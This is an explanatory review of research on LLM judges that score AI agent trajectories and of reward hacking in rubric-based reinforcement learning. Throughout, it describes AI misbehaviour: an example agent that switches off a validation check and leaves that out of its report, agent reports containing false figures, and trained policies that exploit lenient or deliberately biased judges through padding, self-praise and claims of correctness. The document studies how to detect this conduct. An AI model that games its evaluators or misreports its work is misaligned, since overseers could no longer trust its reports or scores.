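Among current judges, the choice between breaking up the requirements and breaking up the agent's claims had the largest effect on accuracy, which it can raise or lower. Breaking up the requirements works better when an omission counts as a failure, such as when an agent never mentions the check it switched off. Breaking up the agent's claims is better for catching false statements in its report.

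Stated criteria helped to the extent that they told the judge what a correct result contains. Splitting the same guidance into a longer list added nothing. Scoring each criterion in a separate call greatly improved some older judges and halved the halo effect in several cheap ones, but it did not make three recent judges more accurate. Separate calls are therefore a reasonable precaution where the extra cost is small, but they are a poor substitute for better evidence or calibration against human scores.

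None of these experiments compared a set of criterion scores with the average of an equal number of overall verdicts. Averaging repeated verdicts may be a weak baseline, however. In Lin's study, averaging three gradings changed none of the main results. In the essay audit, on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's average of three scores was further from the human scores than a second human rater was.

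## Tests on long agent trajectories with human labels

A judge scoring a run with a hundred screenshots has to find the relevant evidence as well as weigh it, so rubrics and separate calls may matter more there than they did for essays and medical answers, where all the evidence is in view. Several teams have had people label long runs and compared judges' verdicts with the labels. The most fully described evaluator is the Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in April 2026. It evaluates agents that operate a web browser.

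### How the Universal Verifier works

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon. After the run, the verifier makes a series of calls to a judge model:

1. It writes a rubric from the task alone and gives each criterion a number of points. Here the criteria are identifying the face wash, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase as far as the last step before payment.
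2. It scores the rubric from the agent's written actions, without any screenshots.
3. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, keeps the few best per criterion and notes what they show.
4. It removes criteria that turned out not to apply. If a user wants the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the price criterion counts only if such a flight exists.
5. It scores the whole rubric again with the selected screenshots, which override anything the agent claimed.
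6. It looks for side effects that nobody requested and deducts points for them.
7. In a separate call, it decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Scoring the rubric twice helps expose false claims, because a judge that sees the screenshots from the start may use them to fill in facts the agent never established. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, although the page it had read gave 2.8%. The method requires many calls, with 65 for a typical run of 47 screenshots and three criteria.

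### Invented criteria and errors counted twice

A judge can score every criterion correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the rubric is bad. Rosset and colleagues found that rubrics written by a model often contain requirements the user never stated. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent got 5 points out of 9 and failed, but without those three criteria the same run got 5 out of 6 and passed.

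Their remedy is to tell the model to include only what the task requires. This works when users state everything they care about. It is riskier for an agent with wide access to a company's systems, since hardly anyone would think to write "don't leave the administrator's password in a log file" in a request. The verifier can then catch such a problem only through its search for side effects.

Rubrics can also penalise one error several times. Another task was to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and looked up Timberlake's net worth. If the last criterion requires Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent loses points twice for miscounting letters once. The Universal Verifier instead scores each step by whether it was reasonable given what the agent had found so far, so the agent loses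 points only for choosing the wrong name.

That makes the rubric score a fairer measure of the agent's work, but it is less useful for judging whether the user got what they wanted, since the user still received the wrong person's net worth. A rubric scored this way therefore needs a separate judgment of the result.

### Process and outcome

Rosset and colleagues call the rubric score the process score and the final verdict the outcome. The two differ mainly when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. If a website requires a login that the agent doesn't have, and the agent says so, it can earn the full process score, but the outcome is still a failure because the user's task wasn't completed.

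Process and outcome scores can differ widely. On a set of web tasks called WebTailBench, the verifier passed 63.5% of runs by a GPT-5-based agent on process, but only 39.9% on outcome. By the verifier's scoring, the agent worked acceptably but didn't deliver the result in at least 23.6% of the runs.

Separate scores also help when the database agent stops at the malformed phone numbers and asks for help. It fails on outcome, as an agent that broke something would, but a developer who also rewards process can give it credit for stopping.

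However, the split between outcome and process scores does not isolate misconduct. An agent that switches off the validation check has still moved all the records, so a judge of the outcome could reasonably decide that the user would be satisfied. The verifier would have to catch the act as a broken instruction or an unrequested side effect. Even then, the process score is a sum of points, so points earned elsewhere could offset the violation. A company that cares about conduct needs a third verdict or a criterion that the agent must meet to pass.

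People also find process harder to judge than outcome. Two annotators who labelled the same runs before seeing the verifier's scores had a kappa of 0.57 on outcome and 0.45 on process. *EVIDENT* divides success into whether the agent completed the task, whether it saw the evidence it needed, and whether its claims match that evidence. On 126 trajectories, three judge models gave the same overall label as people 88–92% of the time. Disagreements were seldom about task success and more often about evidence and claims. Scores for "honest report" in the database rubric will therefore probably be noisier than scores for "task done".

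### Agreement with people, and whose labels

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two evaluators that return a single overall verdict. The WebVoyager evaluator gives a judge model the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no record of its actions. WebJudge gives its judge model the actions and a selection of screenshots, but not the final answer. All the runs came from a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them and outside annotators labelled another 106. The table shows agreement with the human labels on outcome, with false passes as a share of failed runs and false fails as a share of successful ones.

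| Evaluator and judge model | Kappa, 140 runs | False passes | False fails | Kappa, 106 runs | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o (original) | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini (original) | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
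| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier agreed best with the human labels and had the fewest false passes on both sets. Given the same model, the other two evaluators accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones, and WebJudge's kappa on the 140 runs fell.

The verifier still rejected about a third of the real successes. This is acceptable for developers who only want good runs to train on, because they lose only some usable training data. But it makes estimates of how often an agent succeeds much too low.

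The verifier also outperformed the other evaluators without GPT-5.2. On the 140 runs, it reached a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o, compared with WebVoyager's 0.31 with the same model. With o4-mini it reached 0.59, against 0.44 for WebJudge. But its low rate of false passes depends on the model. With GPT-4o, the verifier accepted 36% of the failed runs. When GPT-5.2 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4o only did the scoring, it still accepted 34%, so good rubrics did not make up for a weak scorer.

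These comparisons favour the Universal Verifier in other ways. The in-house experts labelled the 140 runs by the same guidelines that the verifier follows, and the researchers used those runs to revise it through 32 experiments. Its kappa of 0.64 on them partly reflects this tuning, which WebVoyager and WebJudge did not have.

The 106 runs come from a different source, but their labels have a more serious problem. The annotators first judged each run without help, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could revise their labels. The published comparison uses the labels from after they saw the verdict.

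| Labels for the 106 runs | Verifier's kappa | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before annotators saw the verdict | 0.39 | 5% | 62% |
| After they saw it | 0.63 | 4% | 35% |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The independent labels support this for process but not for outcome, where the two annotators had a kappa of 0.57 with each other and the verifier had a kappa of only 0.39 with them.

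The first labels may not be more accurate than the revised ones, though. Annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure after the verifier pointed out a fault. One annotator described a run in which the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another, the agent set all the right filters for a used Porsche but missed a cheaper one in the results. Those are real mistakes, but annotators may also accept an argument for failure that is confident and wrong, and they saw no arguments from WebVoyager or WebJudge. The verifier's true rate of false fails on these runs probably lies between 35% and 62%.

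Even careful annotators apply different standards. A Microsoft expert reviewed 30 runs that another team's annotators had labelled as successes in an earlier benchmark, and rejected eight.

The researchers also had an AI agent continue the tuning. Rosset and colleagues rate one of its changes, which resembles Kahneman's closing judgement, as the most effective. The agent showed the judge the rubric score before the final verdict, and required it to name a specific serious fault before failing a run that had scored 95% or more. However, identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 in different runs, and a repeat without further changes showed that the first good result had been lucky.

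### One call per criterion on long web tasks

The Universal Verifier scores the whole rubric in one call. Jang and colleagues tested the stricter form of separate scoring on their 200 *Odysseys* tasks, which have about six criteria each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged each criterion in a separate call that included the whole run. Annotators marked each criterion as met or unmet in 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, which takes about 81 steps per task. Jang and colleagues also ran WebJudge on these runs for comparison.

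| | Kappa | Accuracy | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single criteria | 0.79 | 92% | – | 4% |
| Whole task, all criteria must hold | 0.85 | 93% | about 13% | 3% |
| Whole task, WebJudge | 0.51 | 75% | about 17% | 30% |

The false-pass rates can be calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Jang and colleagues report. Nearly all of the improvement comes from accepting successful runs that WebJudge rejected. The false-pass rate, which matters most if a bad agent could go into use, is only a little lower. In Microsoft's tests, the improvement over the original evaluators was mainly a reduction in false passes, so the benefit of a rubric varies between systems.

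The human labels favour the judge that scores separate criteria, because annotators rated only the criteria and a run counts as a success if it met all of them. That judge answers the same questions as the annotators, while WebJudge has to infer which details count. A person asked to give an overall verdict might accept a travel plan that lacks one insurance quote, or reject a plan that meets all six criteria but is useless. The study can't show which judge would agree more often with such verdicts.

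The evidence also differs. WebJudge receives a selection of screenshots but not the agent's final answer, which is a serious disadvantage when the task is to find and report information. This must account for some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.51.

*iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate an iPhone, avoids the problem with labels. Four annotators graded 1,094 criteria in 128 runs and also gave each run an overall verdict. The judge model, GPT-5.4 Mini, saw every step and gave its overall verdict and then its criteria grades in a single response. Kahneman warned against that order, yet the judge's kappa with the annotators' overall verdicts was 0.77. The runs are shorter than those in *Odysseys*, at no more than 50 steps, but a judge with a rubric and the complete evidence can evidently do well without separate calls.

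Agreement also depends on the type of criterion. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents respect a user's preferences, reports a kappa of 0.89 on single criteria across 100 runs, with one annotator per run. In *iOSWorld*, the judge made no errors on criteria about whether the agent had tapped or swiped something, but was wrong on about 15% of those about what the agent reported. A high kappa may therefore just mean that most of the criteria are easy to check.

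A judge's accuracy on one agent's runs may also not carry over to another's. All the main runs in *iOSWorld* came from Claude Opus 4.6. The same judge's kappa was 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash. These samples are small, but anyone who validates a judge on one model and then uses it to rank several should check its accuracy on the others too.

### Many criteria in one call

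Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested how well judge models score individual criteria when the evidence is long. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with one piece of agent work, one criterion and a human label. Two groups labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4% of them and then settled the rest. Neither group saw a judge model's answer. In 843 items, the work is a coding trajectory, averaging about 49,000 tokens (word fragments). In the others, it is a research report of about 7,000 tokens.

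When each call gave the judge one criterion, the best judge on coding trajectories, GPT-5.4, had a balanced accuracy of 89.4%. The human labels averaged 90.5% when measured against the final settled labels. On research reports, the best judge reached 94.7% and the human labels 94.5%. The strongest models are therefore about as reliable at this task as one careful annotator, but several weaker models scored between 70% and 80% on the coding trajectories.

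Some judges were too lenient and accepted partial evidence. In one case, the rule was to read a file before editing it, and the judge excused an agent that edited a file it had just created. Other judges were too strict and added requirements, such as specific wording, that weren't in the criterion.

Putting several criteria in one call, instead of one criterion per call, made little difference on the research reports, where scores changed by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. The losses on the coding trajectories were large. The table gives the changes in points.

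| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 | −9.5 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 | +6.6 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 | −15.4 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 | −21.7 |

The likely explanation is that each criterion needs evidence from different places in a long log, and a judge scoring five criteria at once doesn't look for all of it. That would also explain why separate calls made no difference for three recent judges on the short texts in Rao and Callison-Burch.

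The size of these losses is uncertain because Peng and colleagues ran this test on only a fifth of the items, or about 170 coding items. Only 17% of the coding criteria are unmet, so the sample has roughly 30 unmet ones, and half of the balanced accuracy depends on them. If they are spread evenly across the four types of criterion, one changed verdict on an unmet planning criterion could move the overall score by about four points. Chance can explain the odd +6.6 in the table, but it is very unlikely to explain why every judge lost at least 15 points with four or five criteria.

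Large losses aren't inevitable, however. The judge in *iOSWorld* scored between eight and nine criteria per call on average, and its reported errors imply a balanced accuracy of about 84%. Those runs are shorter, though, and the criteria often concern a visible screen. An evaluator can cheaply check whether separate calls are worth the money by rescoring a few dozen labelled trajectories both ways.

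### Repeated votes and different judges

Evaluators can also use extra calls to ask a judge the same question several times and take the majority answer. On the coding trajectories, five votes improved five of the six judges by 0.3 to 4.3 points and did not improve the sixth, and more votes added little.

Peng and colleagues explain this using the probability p that a single call gives the right answer on a criterion. The probability that the majority of three calls is right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p = 0.7, three votes raise the probability of a right answer to 0.78 and five votes raise it to 0.84. If p = 0.3, they lower it to 0.22 and 0.16. Voting makes the judge more consistent, so it reduces errors on criteria the judge usually gets right and increases them on criteria it usually gets wrong.

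For GPT-OSS-120B, about 80% of the coding criteria were of the first kind and 20% of the second. Its balanced accuracy was 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine. Balanced accuracy can fall even when most criteria are of the first kind, because errors on the few unmet criteria count heavily.

Using different models as judges looks more promising. Three leading judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, shared only 20.6% of their errors on coding trajectories and 16.1% on research reports. If these figures are the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent errors would overlap by about 7% at these error rates. The judges' errors are therefore only mildly correlated, with an r of about 0.24, which would make three judges about as informative as two independent ones.

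That is a much better trade-off than on short texts, where other judges repeated nearly all of one model's most confident mistakes. The two results measure different things, though, because judges are most likely to share confident mistakes. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether a vote among the three models beats the best single model.

The judges differ partly because some are stricter than others. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. GPT-5.4 was also the strictest of six judges in *iOSWorld*, where it wrongly rejected 27 runs and wrongly accepted one. Its kappa there was 0.51, compared with 0.77 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. A majority vote would partly correct for differences in strictness, but so would adjusting a single judge's instructions against human labels.

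### Reading a long trajectory in pieces

When a trajectory is too long for a judge to handle at once, an evaluator can divide it into parts. The judge in *VitaBench* reads overlapping windows, keeping a running checklist and carrying relevant information from each window to the next. *VitaBench* compared four versions of this evaluator with human labels, on runs in which an agent had to combine services such as food delivery and travel booking.

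| Version | Kappa | Task accuracy | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows and rubric | 0.83 | 95% | 20% |
| Whole trajectory and rubric | 0.60 | 90% | 19% |
| Windows, no rubric | 0.02 | 22% | 91% |
| Whole trajectory, no rubric | 0.07 | 32% | 82% |

The windows raised kappa a lot, but accuracy on single criteria rose only from 87.6% to 88.5%. The benefit appears large because a few corrected scores can change several verdicts under the all-or-nothing rule. It may be smaller for models that handle long inputs better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge used here.

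The rubric has a large effect, but this is weak evidence about the value of separate scores, because the handwritten rubric also contains facts that a judge without it probably doesn't know. The simulated user in these tasks reveals requirements gradually and mentions some only if the agent asks. The agent may have to infer others, for example by working out from past orders that the user is vegetarian. A judge without the rubric passes a run in which this user gets a steak dinner and sounds satisfied. Lin's exam study supports the same explanation, since the official answer mattered there and the criteria didn't. To test whether separate scores help, the researchers would have had to give the judge without a rubric the same facts in a paragraph.

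Reading in pieces also creates a new kind of error. *VitaBench* marks a criterion as satisfied for good once it is satisfied in one window. This works for "the agent found a restaurant within 500 metres", but not for "the validation check is on", which is true for only the first 139 steps of the database run.

*iOSWorld* compared a judge that saw the whole run with an alternative that looked at each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to satisfy it. The alternative wrongly marked 188 criteria as met, compared with 79 for the whole-run judge, and its kappa on task success was 0.61 instead of 0.77. Windows that carry information forward should have less of this problem than isolated steps, but a criterion about something that must stay true still needs a check at the end, or a rule that lets later evidence cancel earlier credit.

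### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Evaluators with rubrics usually did better in these tests, but they also differed from their rivals in other respects. To find out whether separate scoring itself helps, a study would have to keep five things the same:

- **The judge model and the strictness of its instructions.** Peng and colleagues added one short passage that told judges to be strict. On the sample of coding items, it changed balanced accuracy by anything from −9.2 to +11.8 points, depending on the model.
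- **The evidence.** Both judges should see the same screenshots, actions and final report.
- **Knowledge of the task.** The holistic judge should know everything the rubric contains, but give only one verdict.
- **The number of calls.** Six criterion scores should compete with the average of six overall verdicts.
- **The labels.** People should give an overall verdict without first scoring the criteria or seeing any judge's answer.

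The last condition is feasible. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had three experts label 100 trajectories as passes or failures, with the same information as the judge but without seeing its verdicts. But overall labels can be noisy. In *FinTrace* (2026), a test of agents on financial tasks, annotators ranked the models in the same order on final-answer quality, but their scores differed by up to 0.8 points on a scale of 1 to 5 because they weighed completeness, clarity and accuracy differently. A study would therefore need several annotators per run.

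No 2026 study appears to meet all five conditions, but some isolate one factor properly. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) keeps 860 single-criterion decisions fixed and changes only the judge's access to the execution log. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses one model on 400 trajectories and independently varies whether the judge sees the steps or only the result, and whether it has to judge the steps or only the result. Neither design compares separate scores with an overall verdict, but the second could easily be extended to do so.

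*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It tests three evaluators with each of eight judge models on 1,409 labelled trajectories, allowing each evaluator ten screenshots. In ZeroGUI, the judge gives one verdict under general instructions. OS-Themis divides the trajectory into milestones and checks them. In the paper's own method, the judge gives one verdict from a single prompt containing a rubric for the type of task and up to two checks specific to the request. The table shows averages over the eight models, with false-pass rates calculated from the reported precision and recall.

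| Evaluator | False passes | False fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, one verdict | about 15% | 15% | 85.0% |
| OS-Themis, milestones | about 10% | 25% | 82.7% |
| Task-specific rubric, one verdict | about 13% | 14% | 86.7% |

Dividing the work into milestones made judges stricter and, on average, slightly less accurate. Judges did best overall when they were told what to look for and gave a single verdict, which supports the idea that much of a rubric's value lies in the information it contains. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false passes might still prefer the milestones. The milestone method was also the most accurate of the three with two of the eight judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-VL-235B, and did worst with the smallest judges, so it may need a model that can carry out several steps reliably. A limit of ten screenshots may also hurt this method, which needs evidence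 for each milestone, more than one that looks mainly at the end of the run.

The comparison with repeated verdicts comes from Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of coding trajectories for the same task, one successful and one failed, and measured how often it scored the successful one higher. They took the correct answers from the benchmark's own record of which trajectories succeeded, so human labelling could not favour either method.

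A single evaluation picked the right trajectory 74.7% of the time, and averaging sixteen repeats raised this to 77.4%. Three criteria used alone scored between 75.2% and 76.4%, and their average scored 78.3%. With only 200 trajectories in the test, the 0.9-point lead over sixteen repeats could easily be chance. But if each criterion took only one call, the three criteria did as well as sixteen repeats with about a fifth as many calls. This fits the prediction that errors are less correlated across different questions than across repeats of the same question. The results also suggest that, with the same model and evidence, separate criteria improve accuracy by a few percentage points, far less than the gap between kappas of 0.51 and 0.85 would suggest.

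## Training against scored criteria: judge errors and missing criteria

None of the agents in these tests had trained on the judge's scores. When a developer uses such scores as a reward, training can go wrong in two ways. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may score every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, separate these failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). Their models write single answers to medical and science questions, and these answers are short enough for several judges to check every criterion throughout training.

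### One judge for training, three for checking

The policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. It writes sixteen answers to each question, a training judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud and colleagues ran this training four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two subjects. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the policy's answers with the same rubrics and instructions, but its scores were not used in the reward.

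The main measure is the exploitation rate. It covers the criteria that the training judge newly credits during a given stretch of training:

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / all newly credited criteria.

The first two rows of the table compare each training judge with the panel's majority on the untrained model's answers. The last row gives the exploitation rate during training.

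| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited, as a share of all criteria | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21% | 19–28% |

A judge that wrongly credits only 10% of criteria can still start with an exploitation rate near 39%, because the untrained model meets so few criteria. In medicine, the model meets about 25 of every 100 criteria by the panel's count. The weak judge misses about 7 of those and wrongly credits about 10 others, so 10 of the 28 criteria it credits, or 36%, are errors. Training raises this share further, and by the end the whole panel rejects about two in three of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly credits.

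Even so, the model trained with the weak judge improved by the rubric's own standard. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 25% to 38% by the middle of training and ended at 36%. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the run with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The second half of training with the weak judge added little, and about a fifth of the earlier gain on HealthBench was lost.

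The loss can be much larger. *Rubric Dropout* trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with the same weak judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check its answers to questions from outside the training data. On HealthBench's harder questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the weak judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. Almost all of the weak judge's mistakes favoured the trained model, and at step 600 the judge rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that Claude accepted. The model's late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

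Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored the larger models higher, but at all three sizes, including the original, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. At least in this size range, a more capable policy does not prevent exploitation of a weak judge.

### Three recurring mistakes

To find out why the training judges gave undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the judge's explanation with the panel's objections and describe the fault. The descriptions fall into three main groups. One of the real criteria asks an answer to state that, in pregnancy, the volume of blood plasma rises more than the mass of red cells and so dilutes the blood. Invented answers to it show how each mistake works:

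- **The judge accepts part of a compound criterion.** The answer says that plasma rises more than red cells but never mentions dilution.
- **The judge credits something the answer does not state.** The answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the reason.
- **The judge accepts a related topic.** The answer discusses iron deficiency in pregnancy, which is about blood and pregnancy but is a different cause of anaemia.

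All three mistakes reward vague answers that cover many topics. A policy that mentions many neighbouring topics gives a lenient judge more chances to award credit, even when it cannot supply the specific fact. Splitting a compound criterion into separate yes-or-no questions should reduce the first mistake, but it won't stop a judge from inferring unstated facts or accepting a neighbouring topic.

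Agents can exploit the same judge errors in long trajectories. If a criterion requires the database agent to keep the validation check on and list every rejected record, a lenient judge might accept a log that shows only the list. Peng and colleagues found that judges accepted this kind of partial evidence in coding trajectories from agents that had not been trained to produce it.

A policy can also get high scores from a judge by merely claiming that its answers are correct, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) found. At step 600 of one of its training runs, all eight answers to the same question received full marks in 41.2% of cases. Because the scores were identical, the rubric provided no training signal on those questions.

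### Planting a bias in the judge

In these studies, judge errors and bad answers increase together, so there is some doubt about which causes which. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed much of that doubt by introducing the error deliberately. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a rigid format, phrases of blessing and open self-praise. Because they recorded the two parts of the reward separately, they could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus instead of the task.

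The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. Its HealthBench score was 42.8 before training. It rose to 47.4 after training without a bonus but fell to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. With the other two planted features tested in that set of runs, the scores were 43.2 and 44.4.

The policy began to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On tasks about following instructions, it began to exploit the favoured words at step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute this order to how strongly each feature was associated with success early in training. They divided the odds of a feature appearing in successful answers by its odds in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. Training that rewards success also reinforces features that tend to accompany it,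 so the policy soon produces more of the favoured words and receives the bonus more often.

With only six exploited runs, this pattern is no more than plausible. The bonus was also very large, equal to the ordinary score above which Wang and colleagues counted a task as done. A real judge's bias would be weaker and less regular. If the pattern holds for agents, though, a policy will first exploit the judge's biases toward things that good work usually includes, such as a tidy log or a confident report.

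### Correct scores and worse answers

The medical run with the strong judge shows the other failure. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. So the stronger judges confirmed that training had raised the rubric score, but in their overall assessment the answers had become worse.

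Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and then overall:

| Dimension | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

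The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The trained model did worse than the untrained one in all four runs, but the gap was smaller when the judge was strong. With the weak judge, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. The better judge removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science, which is a good reason to start by using a better judge, even though some of the decline remains.

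Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same failure with the same model and rubrics from the same collection, but a different training judge. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model on only 3.1% of medical questions and 38.6% of science questions. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, for example, the trained model answers, signs off with "Stay well!" and starts again with a more detailed version that lists the same drugs. It signs off again and starts another round before the length limit cuts it off. In a physics problem, it correctly calculates that the work done around a closed curve is 2π. It then adds a check that wrongly describes the force field as conservative, which would make the work zero, and has to explain away the contradiction.

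### What the rubrics left out

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this failure to an imbalance in the rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on things an answer must contain and little on things it must avoid. Half of the total weight is for specific assertions, like the one about plasma. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

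Over training, the share of presence criteria the policy met, which carried most of the weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet the judges without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before, so the policy had learned to add the warnings without making its advice any safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort from unrewarded to rewarded work.

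Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training and found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53). The number of absence criteria met had zero correlation with length. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims (0.20), but not a larger *share* of false claims (−0.01), so the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

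These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause. Their second data set, HealthBench, cannot show it either. Its rubrics give 22.5% of the weight to absence criteria, and the overall rating on its questions fell by only 0.24 points. But the model had already been trained on the unbalanced rubrics, so the balance of HealthBench's own rubrics could not have influenced the model's answers.

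Ryu and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing the rubrics before training. Giving absence criteria more weight raised the trained model's win rate in medicine only from 3.1% to 8.5% and barely shortened its answers, which suggests that low weight was not the whole problem. Adding two general criteria, which required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, raised the win rate from 3.1% to 4.3%.

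So the imbalance in weight is at most part of the explanation. The existing absence criteria may cover particular mistakes, such as inventing eligibility rules, which have little to do with padding. The training judge may also be bad at recognising padding. In tests by Ryu and colleagues, its verdicts on whether a sentence was necessary correlated at 0.53 with those of three frontier models, compared with 0.72 for whether an answer met a criterion. Adding up the scores may also be the problem, since two new criteria have little effect on a long sum.

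### Whether judges without a rubric are a fair standard

The evidence for this second failure depends on the judges without the rubric being right about which answers are better. Their instructions are one reason to doubt them. These judges lack the rubric for the particular question, but they follow a general one, scoring five fixed dimensions before giving an overall rating. Two of these dimensions, conciseness and relevance, directly penalise padding. The scale for factual correctness counts false claims, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate will score lower. The instructions also tell the judge to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes.

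Different judge instructions can reverse the result. Ryu and colleagues trained one variant whose answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues had used and 88.6% under another set. Ryu and colleagues did not report how the model trained in the standard way performed under the second set, so its 3.1% win rate may overstate how bad its answers were. Repeating the same advice three times is plainly a fault, but in milder cases the verdict depends heavily on how much weight the judge's instructions give to brevity.

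A built-in preference for short answers among the judge models is a less likely explanation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length preferences vary between model families. Some judges favoured padded answers, Claude leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no preference for length in any of 21 judge models on one common test. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, each of the three panel members separately preferred the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of questions. Judges from three companies are unlikely to share one bias that strongly, although they all received the same instructions.

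Direct evidence from people is thin and mixed. In *EvoRubric* (2026), three annotators compared medical answers on the same dimensions without knowing which model had written them. One model's answers were more concise and relevant but less often the more complete. Annotators still preferred its answers overall in 60% of the decided comparisons with one rival and 56% with another, which suggests that people also accept some loss of coverage for a tighter answer. With only 50 questions, those margins could easily be chance. *ResearchQA* (2025) found that judge models agreed better with experts about science answers when they had a rubric than when they judged directly. Both findings could be true, because the answers in *ResearchQA* came from systems that had not trained on the rubrics. A rubric may be a good guide to ordinary answers but a poor guide to answers from a policy that has learned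 to satisfy it.

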